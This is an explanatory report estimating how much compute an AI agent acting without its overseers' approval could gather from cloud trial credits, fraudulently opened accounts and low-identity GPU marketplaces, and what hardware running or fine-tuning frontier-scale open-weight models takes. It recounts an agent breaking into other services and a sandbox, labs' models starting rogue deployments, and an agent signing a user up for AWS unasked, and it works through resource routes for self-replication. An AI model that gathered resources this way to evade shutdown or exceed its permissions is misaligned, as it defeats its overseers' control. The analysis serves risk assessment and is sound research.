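# How much compute an AI agent could gather through unsanctioned accounts

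## Unsanctioned accounts and the three ways an agent could use them

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools to take actions such as browsing the web, running code or filling in forms. It needs a computer to run on, and the computers suited to large AI models are expensive and mostly sit in other people's data centres. Anyone who wants to use one usually opens an account with a cloud provider, a company that rents out machines over the internet. An agent acting without permission might collect the free credit that providers give new customers, sign up under a false name, or rent from a marketplace that collects little information about its customers.

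Researchers care about this because an agent with its own supply of computing power would be harder to switch off. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the skills involved: getting and managing resources, avoiding shutdown, and coping with new problems. Most agents today have no such supply. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "resource-dependent", meaning that a human operator provides their accounts, computing power and means of payment. The operator can shut an agent down by stopping its process or revoking its login.

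### What an agent runs on

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one such "open-weight" model, Ergo, in the first week of December 2026, as Hof (2026) reports in *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers*. Other developers keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access instead. A customer with an account sends text to the hosted model over the internet, gets text back, and pays by the token, a fragment of a word.

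A model alone does nothing between requests. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, points out that turning a model into an agent takes another layer of software, usually called a scaffold. The scaffold breaks a goal into steps, calls tools in the right order, and after each step keeps prompting the model for the next one. It also stores the agent's notes and a record of what has happened so far. All of this is ordinary software that runs on ordinary machines.

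Running the weights is the expensive part. It takes GPUs, graphics processors that do many simple calculations at once. For a model to work at full speed, its weights must be in the GPUs' own fast memory. GPUs are rented by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU used for one hour. Eight GPUs running for three hours use 24 GPU-hours, the same as one GPU running for a day.

An agent's scaffold and weights can be in different places. As Bollinger and colleagues note, an agent that runs its own weights needs the hardware locally, while an agent that calls a hosted model can work from a consumer laptop with an internet connection. How useful an account is to an agent depends mostly on whether the agent runs its own weights or calls a hosted model.

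### Why accounts stand in the way

A coding agent needs "an account, a way to pay, and an API token" before it can put a program online through a cloud provider, according to Cloudflare (2026), which runs websites and software for its customers. An API token is a string of characters that lets a program use the provider's service. Until recently, a human handled all three.

AWS asks for an email address, contact details, a valid payment method, a billing address and a code sent to a phone to open an ordinary account. Activation usually takes minutes but can take a day. The provider also sets a quota, which caps how many GPUs the account may use at once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, notes that the rules requiring financial firms to identify their customers assume a human account holder. When software controls the account, it is unclear who the customer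 is.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that in tests of whether models could copy themselves, the models managed many of the component tasks, such as starting up rented cloud machines, but struggled with identity verification.

That finding is quickly becoming outdated, because cloud companies have begun to let agents sign up for accounts. Since April 2026, an agent has been able to open a Cloudflare account and start a paid subscription for its user. Cloudflare says a human can be involved to grant permission but does not have to enter card details. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) reports a similar demonstration from November by Rohini Gaonkar, who works for AWS. Gaonkar's coding agent set up an AWS account from a single prompt, with $100 of credit and no card required until the user chose a paid plan. However, AWS says in its documentation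 that it might request payment information at sign-up, that it places a temporary $1 hold during verification to prevent fraud, and that some customers will not qualify for the free tier.

In both schemes, the agent acts for a user who asked it to. The schemes still suggest that the clerical work of opening an account will not hold agents back for long, though the need for an identity and money behind the account may.

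### What counts as an unsanctioned account

An unsanctioned account route is a way of getting computing power through an account that the agent's overseers did not approve. The provider's approval does not matter, so an account can comply with all of the provider's terms and still be unsanctioned.

An agent could use unsanctioned accounts in three ways, each limited by different things. The mildest is collecting trial credits. AWS, for example, offers new customers up to $200 in credits on a free plan that lasts six months. The provider sets the amount in advance, so the agent gets a small, known sum per account, times the number of accounts it can open and keep.

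An agent could run up much larger bills on accounts opened with false or stolen details, since many providers charge after the customer has used the machines. The limit is time, because each account lasts only until the provider or the cardholder notices the fraud. Human fraudsters have worked this way for years, and their record is the best available guide to how much compute an agent might get.

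Low-identity marketplaces rent out machines, often belonging to other people, and ask for little proof of who the customer is. An agent using one still has to pay the full price, and it can rent only the machines that owners are offering.

Breaking in is one of several related routes to computing power that raise different questions. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent used exposed credentials to get into other people's online accounts, as Lacsina (2026) reports in *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*. It also broke into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, on the cloud platform Modal and launched a wider attack from there, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026). What an intruder gets depends on what the victims own and how well they guard it, not on free offers or sign-up checks.

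An agent might also misuse an account that the company running it already has. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an investigation inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, which concluded that models at all four could start "minimal rogue deployments", for instance to get more computing power. This could yield far more compute than any trial credit, because these companies already have enormous numbers of GPUs and the agent wouldn't need to open an account, but it would have to get past the company's own monitoring.

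An agent could also earn money honestly. Qu and colleagues consider agents that support themselves this way, and they set the threshold at the point where expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that passes this threshold and rents machines openly is an ordinary customer, and the compute it can gather depends on how much it can earn. However, Qu and colleagues note that an agent with money is still tied to a particular host or "identity-gated account", and that shutting down that one instance can disable the agent whatever its balance. If the agent's overseers never approved the account, it is unsanctioned even when the agent spends only honest earnings through it.

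An agent doesn't have to be scheming to do any of this. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it and also signed him up for AWS services he had not requested. This is a single anecdote, and nothing in it suggests that the agent was gathering resources for itself. But nobody approved the sign-up, so it counts as unsanctioned under the definition above.

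### Why a large total can be useless

Comparing the total GPU-hours these accounts could supply with what a large model uses would be misleading, because GPU-hours measure only one of the four things that matter, which is how much calculation an agent can do. The agent also needs enough GPU memory at one moment to run a given model at all. The other two are the speed of the links between machines and uptime, the share of time each machine or account stays usable.

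Suppose a model's weights fill 500 gigabytes (GB), roughly what a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) need at four bits each. Suppose also that an agent has opened 1,000 accounts, each good for 20 hours on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory. In this invented example, the agent has 20,000 GPU-hours, as many as a server with eight 80 GB GPUs would provide in 104 days.

But the agent can't run its model in any useful way. One account gives it room for about 3% of the weights. Using the accounts one after another would give it that much room for more than two years, but never room for more of the model. It could keep the rest on disk and load the model piece by piece, but the GPU would then spend nearly all its time waiting. The eight-GPU server holds 640 GB at once, so the whole model fits, with some space left for the work in progress. An hour on that server uses eight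 GPU-hours and is more useful to this agent than most of the GPU time it could gather through the accounts.

Thirty-two of the small GPUs together could just about hold the weights, and forty would match the server's memory. But with the model split across forty machines, intermediate results have to travel between them for every token it produces. A one-gigabit internet connection carries an eighth of a gigabyte a second, while GPUs inside a good server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second.

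Uptime also gets worse. If each of the forty machines is available 95% of the time, and they fail independently, all forty are available together only about 13% of the time (0.95^40). Spare machines and software designed for slow links would help, but the agent would have to open and maintain more accounts to get the spares.

Published offers are easy to misread because credits and quotas limit different things. A trial credit of $200 limits total spending, whether the money is spent slowly or quickly, while a quota limits how much compute an account can use at one time. An account with plenty of credit but a quota of one small GPU cannot run a model that needs eight large ones.

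### What the agent might run

Suppose an agent does get hold of some accounts. It could do three quite different things with them.

The most alarming use is to run a full copy of a frontier-scale model, one about as large as the strongest current ones. For this the agent needs hundreds of gigabytes of GPU memory at once, on machines with fast links between them, for as long as it intends to run the copy. It also needs the model's weights, which a cloud account does not provide. Developers of closed models do not release their weights, so an agent built on one would first have to get a very large file out of its developer's systems. If it failed, no amount of compute would let it copy itself. An agent built on a large open-weight model can download the weights and needs only the hardware.

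A more modest plan is to run a small open-weight model that fits on one or two GPUs. Adding up GPU-hours is much less misleading here, because every machine that can hold the model is useful by itself. If a provider closes one account, the agent loses one copy of the model and the others keep running. However, a small model is generally weaker than the best large ones of its day. If the agent started out on a closed frontier model, the small model would also be a different model acting on the agent's notes and instructions, not really a copy of the agent.

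The cheapest option is to leave the weights where they are. The agent runs its scaffold on a small rented server and calls a hosted model through an account, and the provider handles memory and links. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the agent would not need to take any weights out of a laboratory. It could still reason with a frontier-scale model, but it would need money for tokens. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens a day, at a cost of around $75. At that rate, $200 would last less than three days. The estimate is rough and excludes the text the model reads, which providers also charge for.

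The weakness of this arrangement is that every step of the agent's reasoning runs on someone else's machines. Bollinger and colleagues call this the "inference chokepoint", inference being the running of a trained model, and they consider it the most reliable place to look for an agent that has escaped its overseers. They based this judgement on existing literature and 14 expert interviews, because there was no confirmed case to study. The dependence itself is hardly in doubt, because if the provider closes the account and the agent has no other, the scaffold can keep running on its small server but has no model to call.

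## What running and fine-tuning a frontier-scale model requires

An agent that doesn't rely on anyone's hosted model has to run the weights itself. The hardware this takes can be estimated mostly by multiplication, using a reference model and a reference machine. The model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has published several open-weight models of this shape under the name Kimi K2, so the estimates can be checked against real files and installation guides. The machine is a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, such as Nvidia H100s, for a total of 640 GB.

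### Memory for the weights

The memory that the weights occupy is a single product:

*weight memory = parameters × bytes per parameter*

Developers often release weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. At that precision, the reference model takes up 2 terabytes (TB), or 2,000 GB, which is slightly more than three of the servers can hold.

Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each weight with fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit scheme, software divides the weights into small groups, stores one scale factor for each group, and records each weight as one of 16 levels on that scale. The rounding loses some accuracy. The loss is usually hard to notice at 8 bits but can matter at 4, so some developers keep training the model with the rounding switched on until it performs well despite the lower precision. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, a newer and larger model, according to *Kimi K3*,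 a technical profile by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. People also make 3-bit and 2-bit versions of large models, but quality falls faster at those sizes.

At 4 bits per parameter, the reference model takes up 500 GB, as in the earlier example, and fits on the server, but at 8 bits it takes up 1 TB and is too large. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to running the 8-bit version with popular serving software, lists a minimum of 16 H800 GPUs, which also have 80 GB of memory each.

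The 500 GB figure is a bit low. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, puts the 4-bit files of a real trillion-parameter model at about 594 GB, nearly a fifth more. Part of the excess is the scale factors, and the rest comes from parts of the model that developers leave at higher precision because rounding does more damage there. In Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis, these parts include the attention layers (which relate each token to the earlier ones), the output layer and the components that process images.

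The reference model therefore needs at least 500 GB, and about 600 GB is a better estimate of what an agent would have to load. That barely fits in 640 GB. By the same formula, smaller models need much less memory. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB GPU and a 122-billion-parameter model on two.

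### Why the inactive parameters still count

A model can need room for a trillion parameters but use only 32 billion for each token because of a design called mixture of experts. Most layers in such a model contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each of these layers. The router picks 16 for each token, and two more process every token. Amazon's Ergo has 256 and uses eight at a time plus one shared expert, according to *Ergo*, the model's entry in the software directory TrustList.

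The next token may go to quite different experts, which aren't known until the router has run, so all the experts must be quickly accessible. The reference model stores all its parameters, though it uses only 3.2% of them at each step.

This greatly benefits a company with racks of GPUs, which gets the quality of a huge model while doing only as much processing as a much smaller one requires. It helps an agent piecing together small machines far less, because it doesn't reduce the need for fast memory in one place.

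### The cache that grows with the text

Weights are not the only thing in memory. As a model works through a text, it computes some numbers for every token in every layer and keeps them, so that it need not redo the work each time it adds a token. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows in proportion to the text:

*cache = tokens × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number*

The Kimi K2 models compress their cache heavily. They store 576 numbers per token in each of their 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token at 2 bytes per number. The cache for a text of 262,144 tokens, the longest that the later K2 models accept, takes up about 18 GB.

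The usual way of splitting such a model over eight GPUs puts a full copy of the compressed cache on each one, so an 18 GB cache does not fit, even though the server has 46 GB to spare. Each GPU already holds about 74 GB of weights, which leaves less than 6 GB, and the serving software takes perhaps 2 GB of that for working space. The remaining memory has room for roughly 50,000 tokens. More efficient ways of splitting the cache can raise that number, but the server is clearly near its limit.

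The GPU rental company Hyperstack calls eight 80 GB GPUs the minimum practical configuration for Kimi K2.6 and recommends the H200, which has 141 GB of memory, for customers with longer texts or many users. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s as the smallest unit for running a 4-bit K2 model at its full text length. vLLM's *Kimi K2.7 Code* guide specifies eight H200s, or about 640 GB of total memory on other GPUs.

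Text length matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the record of the agent's actions is part of what the model reads. Bollinger and colleagues' very active agent writes 5 million tokens a day, so it would write 50,000 in about 15 minutes. After that, the scaffold would have to summarise the record or drop the oldest parts. Agents do this routinely and it works up to a point, but an agent on the smallest server that holds its model would have to do it all day.

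### Speed

To produce a token, the hardware has to read every active parameter out of memory. When a model is working on a single text, this reading takes much longer than the calculation. The eight H100s could do the arithmetic for one token of the reference model in about 8 millionths of a second at their full rate, while reading 16 GB (32 billion parameters at half a byte each) takes them about 600 millionths. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its memory, therefore sets a ceiling:

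*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ active bytes per token*

Each H100 in a standard eight-GPU server reads about 3.35 TB a second from memory, so the whole server reads about 26.8 TB a second and can generate at most about 1,700 tokens a second.

No real server gets near that ceiling on a single text. One reason is that every token uses the parts that developers leave at 16 bits, such as attention. If a third of the active parameters stay at 16 bits, each token requires reading 32 GB instead of 16, which halves the ceiling. The GPUs also have to combine their results about twice in each layer. Over 61 layers, at 10 millionths of a second each time, those exchanges alone take 1.2 thousandths of a second, twice as long as reading 16 GB.

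Even so, a few hundred tokens a second is more than enough, since the very active agent above averages 58. The model could therefore run on slower hardware, and the formula shows roughly how much slower.

| Where the weights sit | Approximate bandwidth | Ceiling at 16 GB per token | Ceiling at 32 GB per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200 GPUs | 38.4 TB/s | 2,400 tokens/s | 1,200 tokens/s |
| Eight H100 GPUs | 26.8 TB/s | 1,700 tokens/s | 840 tokens/s |
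| Main memory of a modern server processor | 0.46 TB/s | 29 tokens/s | 14 tokens/s |
| One fast solid-state drive | 0.007 TB/s | 0.4 tokens/s | 0.2 tokens/s |

The third row shows that a frontier-scale model can run without GPUs. Large servers with 768 GB or more of ordinary memory are common, and they rent for much less than eight GPUs do. On one of these, the 4-bit reference model might write 10 tokens a second, or about 860,000 a day. That is enough for a working agent, though it is only a sixth of what the very active agent uses.

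A model running on server processors would be slowest at reading new text. It can process many tokens of an incoming text at once, so calculation speed is the bottleneck. Reading takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or 6.4 × 10^15 operations for a document of 100,000 tokens. Eight H100s at 40% of their peak rate finish this in two seconds, while a server processor that sustains 3 trillion operations a second needs 36 minutes. The cache saves the result, so the agent processes each new piece of text only once, but agents that browse the web or read code take in new text constantly.

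At the rates in the table, a model read from a drive would take between 8 and 15 minutes to generate a 200-token reply. Keeping the most frequently used experts in main memory shortens this somewhat.

A good server can run many agents at once, because the GPUs can read each parameter once and use it for every text the model is processing. Even if the texts together used every expert at every step, eight H200s could read all 594 GB in about 15 milliseconds, so each text could advance by up to 65 tokens a second. Those GPUs also have room for roughly 900,000 tokens of cache, enough for twenty agents with 45,000 tokens each. Most of the hardware is therefore needed just to get the first copy of a large model running, and another agent can then share that server with almost no additional hardware.

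### The strongest open-weight models are larger

The largest open-weight models had about a trillion parameters in 2025, but there are now larger ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked the models available on 3 December 2026 on a common scale, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among those with open weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with further training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* states that K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. Raschka ranks Ergo first among American models.

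| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB GPUs needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB (formula) | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 594 GB (files) | 8 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 626 GB (files) | 8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB (formula) | 18 |

Ergo is close to the reference model in size, and its 4-bit files would leave less than 2 GB free on each GPU of the reference server. That is too little in practice, so Ergo needs larger GPUs or a second server. Of the other big open-weight models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, some would fit on the reference server and some would not. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, Inkling 975 billion and GLM-5.2 744 billion.

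Kimi K3.1 Pro needs much more memory, and the formula again gives too low a figure. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a report by a user who got K3 working on two H200 servers, records 102.75 GB of weights on each of the 16 GPUs. That makes 1,644 GB, though some of the same weights may be stored on more than one GPU. Holding this much would take 21 GPUs with 80 GB each, so an agent would need three of the reference servers with fast links between them. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), as SemiAnalysis notes, but that advice suits a business with many customers, and the user's report shows that 16 large GPUs are enough. One of the two serving programs the user tried, however, failed because of a memory bug while loading the weights.

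Long texts now take less memory, because only 24 of K3's 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. The other 69 keep a fixed-size summary, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Based on the settings SemiAnalysis lists, a million-token text would need 25 to 30 GB for the growing cache and a few hundred megabytes for the summaries. A K2 model would need about 74 GB for the same text, if it could accept one that long.

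By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, because the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score that much earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind. But a single index can hide larger gaps on particular kinds of task. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo and its rivals on private sets of tasks. On the set with the longest tasks, the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6, compared with 20.5 for Ergo and 13.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon had reason to make its own model look good, so the gap to the closed model is probably not an artefact of the test. An agent running on its own accounts would also face long tasks without supervision.

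Developers of the strongest closed models mostly do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders can only estimate how much memory these models need. An open model with 2.8 trillion parameters roughly matches the closed models of three months earlier, so a range of 1 to 10 trillion seems reasonable, though it is a guess. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 500 GB to 5 TB and require one to eight of the reference servers, not counting memory for the cache.

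### Fine-tuning

An agent that has moved to an open-weight model might adapt it, for instance by training it on records of the agent's earlier work. Ordinary training needs far more memory than running the model because it must also store information about how each weight should change.

Most large models learn with an optimiser called Adam or a close relative. For each parameter, training computes a gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, *m*, and another of its square, *v*, and after each batch of examples it updates the parameter like this:

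*new value = old value − learning rate × m ÷ √v*

The full version adds small corrections. Dividing by √v gives smaller steps to parameters whose gradients are large or erratic. In the usual set-up, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 each for *m* and *v*.

The reference model therefore needs 16 TB of memory, which takes 200 GPUs of 80 GB, or 25 servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 45 TB and 70 servers. A mixture-of-experts design does not lower these requirements, because a batch of many tokens uses practically every expert, and each of them needs an update. Storing the averages at lower precision can reduce the requirement to 6–10 bytes per parameter, which still takes at least ten servers. These figures exclude the intermediate results that training also has to hold in memory.

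Low-rank adaptation gets around most of this. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. A layer's weights form a large grid of numbers, the matrix *W*. The method leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

*W + B × A*

where *B* has as many rows as *W* but only a few columns, and *A* has as many columns as *W* but only a few rows. Take a square matrix 7,168 numbers on each side, the width of Kimi K3's layers. It holds 51 million numbers. With 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, the addition has about 229,000, or less than half a per cent as many. Only those need gradients and running averages.

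Suppose the additions total a billion parameters across the whole model, which is a generous estimate. At 16 bytes each, they take 16 GB. The frozen weights can stay at 4 bits, but they must remain in memory because every training example passes through them in both directions. Training therefore needs about 610 GB plus space for intermediate results. That is too tight for the reference server but fits comfortably on eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB. Low-rank adaptation removes nearly all the extra memory that training needs, but an agent without enough memory to run the model still can't fine-tune it.

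Processing turns out to be cheap. A standard estimate is

*operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens*

with two operations per parameter to run the model forwards and four to work back through it for the gradients. With frozen weights the true number is lower, since the method skips their gradients. Take 100 million tokens of training text, the equivalent of several hundred books. The reference model needs 6 × 32 billion × 100 million, or about 1.9 × 10^19 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 a second at its peak, and at 40% of that the job takes 48,000 seconds, or 13 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs finish it in under two hours. Small amateur jobs on mixture-of-experts models often run much less efficiently, but even at 10% of peak the total is only 53 GPU-hours. For Kimi K3.1 Pro at 40% it is 43.

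An agent with access to the right server for one afternoon could therefore fine-tune a frontier-scale model.

It is less clear how much this fine-tuning would help. A few hundred books' worth of examples can change a model's style and habits or teach it a particular kind of task, but they will not make it as capable as its successor. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from K3 through large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This takes much more computing than fine-tuning on examples because the model has to generate all the attempts.

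Training a new model from scratch is not feasible. A very large run uses roughly 10^26 operations, which would take about 70 million GPU-hours at the same 40% utilization. That is five million times as much compute as the fine-tuning job, and it would take the reference server nearly a thousand years.

### What the server costs

GPU prices vary widely between providers and from month to month, but two rough assumptions are enough for comparing accounts. A GPU-hour costs $8 at a large cloud's list price and $2 on a marketplace where many owners compete. Neither figure is a quote from a particular provider.

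A server of eight GPUs running for a 30-day month uses 5,760 GPU-hours.

| | At $2 per GPU-hour | At $8 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens (13 GPU-hours) | about $27 | about $107 |
| One server for an hour | $16 | $64 |
| One server for a month | $11,520 | $46,080 |
| Three servers for a month (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | $34,560 | $138,240 |
| Training from scratch (70 million GPU-hours) | $140 million | $560 million |

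A server's rent is the same whether it is busy or idle, so renting one is poor value for a single agent. According to TrustList, Amazon's hosted service charges $3 per million tokens that Ergo writes. Ignoring the charge for text the model reads, a server at $16 an hour would have to write more than 5 million tokens an hour to beat that price. The very active agent writes 5 million a day. Legitimate businesses have the same problem. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) modelled the use of AI in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's network for attacks. At typical workloads, a team that ran its own model spent more on GPUs than the model saved.

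Interruptions add to the cost, because an agent that loses its account has to download the weights again unless it has kept a copy somewhere the new machine can reach quickly. Downloading 594 GB over a connection of one gigabit a second takes 79 minutes. At the large cloud's price, a $200 credit would pay for a little over three hours on the server, and this download would take up more than one of those hours.

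## What trial offers and low-identity marketplaces supply on paper

A $200 credit pays for three hours on the reference server only if the provider lets a new customer spend it on eight large GPUs. The big clouds generally don't allow this. They limit which machines a trial account can start, as well as how much credit it gets.

### Trial credits at the large clouds

| Provider | Credit | Length of trial | GPUs during the trial | Date of figures |
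|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $100 at sign-up, up to $100 more for completing set activities | Up to 6 months | None when the plan began | Credit: late 2026; GPUs: July 2025 |
| Google Cloud | $300 | 90 days | None | December 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | $200 | 30 days | No quota increases for trial accounts | July 2025 |

According to Google Cloud, trial customers cannot add GPUs to a virtual machine (a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer) or ask for a larger quota. Google's trial terms from January 2025 also limited customers to eight processor cores at once.

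The limit on cores matters because it also limits memory, and a frontier-scale model can run, slowly, in a server's ordinary memory. A standard high-memory machine has about 8 GB per core, so eight cores come with about 64 GB, roughly a ninth of what the reference model needs. A small model with 27 billion parameters would fit, since it takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, but it would generate fewer than four tokens a second if the eight cores can read a combined 50 GB a second. A small mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters could be nine times faster. This machine costs very roughly 50 cents an hour, so $300 would keep it running for 25 days.

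Google Cloud customers can unlock GPUs by upgrading to a paid account, and they keep any remaining credit until the 90 days are up. The credit may not pay for GPUs, though, because Google restricts it to "products and services covered by the Free Trial", and the trial doesn't cover GPUs. After the upgrade, Google charges the customer's card for anything the credit doesn't cover.

AWS suspends a free-plan account after six months or when the credit runs out, and deletes its contents 90 days later unless the customer starts paying. The free plan excludes services that AWS says "would immediately consume the entire Free Tier credit amount". An eight-GPU server at $64 an hour would come close to doing that. At its launch in July 2025, the plan allowed only a few small types of virtual machine, none with a GPU.

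AWS has since changed how customers sign up and now lists the services that the new kind of account can use. The list includes EC2, which rents out virtual machines, but rules out buying Capacity Blocks, which are advance reservations of groups of GPUs. AWS does not mention ordinary GPU machines in the list.

The figure for Azure comes from InfoQ (2025), a news site for software developers. Microsoft does not raise quotas on free-trial subscriptions, so a customer who wants a higher quota must first upgrade to a paid subscription.

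These credits are only for new customers. AWS refuses the credit to anyone who has ever had an AWS account. Google refuses it to anyone who has taken the trial before or has ever paid for Google Cloud, Google Maps Platform or Firebase, its service for app developers. An agent would have to pass as a new customer to collect a second credit from the same provider.

### Quotas on paid accounts

Moving to a paid account doesn't automatically give a customer access to eight GPUs. AWS and Google have long set the default GPU quota for new accounts at zero, or at most one or two smaller GPUs. AWS counts its quotas in virtual processors, and its eight-H100 machine has 192 of them, so a customer needs a quota of at least 192 in the right category to start one machine.

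To raise a quota, the customer files a request in the provider's console, giving the machine type, region and amount. Providers tend to approve small increases automatically and refer large ones to staff, who may look at the account's payment history or ask what the machines are for. Staff have good reason to question a new account that asks for eight of the most sought-after GPUs, if only because the customer could run up a bill of $1,536 a day.

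Approval gives the customer permission to start the machines, but it doesn't reserve any. If the region has no eight-GPU servers free, the customer has to wait or try elsewhere.

### What one account yields

Credit and quota combine in a simple formula:

*GPU-hours from one account = the smaller of (credit ÷ price per GPU-hour) and (GPU quota × hours the account stays open)*

The largest credit in the table, $300, buys 37.5 GPU-hours at the large-cloud price of $8 per GPU-hour, enough to run a server with eight GPUs for 4.7 hours. Running that server for a month takes 5,760 GPU-hours, which would use up the credit of about 154 accounts, and this would work only if the provider allowed each account eight GPUs at once. The same month would take 231 accounts with AWS's full $200 credit, or 461 with the $100 that AWS gives at sign-up.

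Even 154 accounts are too few if the agent has to download its model again on every account. The download time is charged too, and at one gigabit a second it comes to 79 minutes. That leaves about 3.4 hours of useful running per account and raises the total to 214 accounts. Cloud servers often have much faster connections, which would bring the total back towards 154.

The quota matters far more than the download does.

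| GPUs allowed at once | GPU-hours from $300 at $8 | What the account can run | Accounts for a month of the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5 | The reference model for 4.7 hours | 154 |
| 1 | 37.5 | A small model for 37.5 hours | No single account can hold it |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing that needs a GPU | No number is enough |

The bottom row is the realistic one for Google's trial, and probably for AWS's free plan too. Opening more accounts there doesn't help the agent, because each one adds zero to the total. The 154-account figure is best read as the number of accounts the plan would need if providers were much more careless than they are.

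In the middle row, an agent that somehow had 154 accounts with one large GPU each could run 154 copies of a small model for a day and a half, or eight copies for a month.

Google's $300 credit can't be spent on another company's marketplace, so the agent would need actual money to rent there. At the marketplace price of $2 per GPU-hour, $300 buys 150 GPU-hours, or almost 19 hours on the server. A month on the server costs $11,520.

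### Free notebooks and small free machines

Some services offer free access to GPUs without any credit. The best known are notebooks, web pages where a user writes code and runs it on the provider's machine. Students and hobbyists use them to learn machine learning. Other free offers have no GPU but can run ordinary software.

| Service | Processor and memory | Session length | Limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
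| Kaggle notebooks | One P100 GPU with 16 GB, or two T4 GPUs with 16 GB each | Up to 12 hours | About 30 hours a week | 2025 |
| Google Colab, free version | Usually one T4 GPU with 16 GB, not guaranteed | Up to 12 hours | Varies with demand; Google does not publish it | 2025 |
| Google Compute Engine, free machine | Part of a processor and 1 GB; no GPU | Continuous | One machine per month | December 2026 |
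| Google Agent Engine | Ordinary processors | Billed by use | 50 processor-hours and 100 GB-hours of memory a month | December 2026 |
| AWS Builder Center sandbox | A temporary AWS account | A few hours | Nothing is kept afterwards | August 2026 |

The notebooks supply more GPU-hours than the trial credits, but on old, small GPUs. Kaggle allows 30 hours a week on two T4s, which is 60 GPU-hours every week, whereas $300 at a large cloud buys 37.5 GPU-hours once. Two T4s together hold 32 GB, about a twentieth of the reference model, and each reads its memory at roughly a tenth of the speed of an H100.

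They do suit small models. The 27-billion-parameter model discussed earlier would fit across the two cards at 4 bits and could generate at most about 24 tokens a second. But it could run for only 30 hours a week, or 18% of the time. The agent would also have to restart at least every 12 hours and fetch its files again unless it had stored them somewhere. Kaggle also requires a verified phone number before a notebook can use a GPU.

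The free machine from Google is tiny, but it could be more useful to an agent than the notebooks. It can't run a useful language model, but it could run a scaffold, which spends most of its time waiting for a hosted model to reply. The offer has no end date, although Google Cloud can withdraw it with 30 days' notice. The machine needs an active billing account, and a trial billing account closes after 90 days, so an agent would need a working payment method to keep the machine longer.

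The allowance for outgoing data is 1 GB a month. If each request to the hosted model carries 50,000 tokens of text, at about four bytes per token, 1 GB covers 5,000 requests, or about 170 a day. A busy agent would exceed that and have to pay for the rest, though probably only a few dollars.

Agent Engine is Google's service for hosting the software side of agents. Its 50 free processor-hours a month would keep one core busy for about two days. The AWS sandbox is for trying out tutorials. InfoQ (2026) describes it as a way to use AWS for a few hours without keeping anything, so it would give an agent little more than a place to run code briefly.

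### Low-identity marketplaces

Owners on these marketplaces range from data centres with spare servers to people with a gaming computer. A listing usually gives the GPU model, memory, connection speed, price and a score for how reliably the machine has stayed online. The customer chooses a machine and can start running software on it within minutes.

Most listings have one to eight GPUs. Consumer cards are common, including the popular RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. Eight of them have 192 GB in total, about a third of what the reference model needs. The larger marketplaces also list servers with eight 80 GB GPUs, but these are a minority and other customers want them too.

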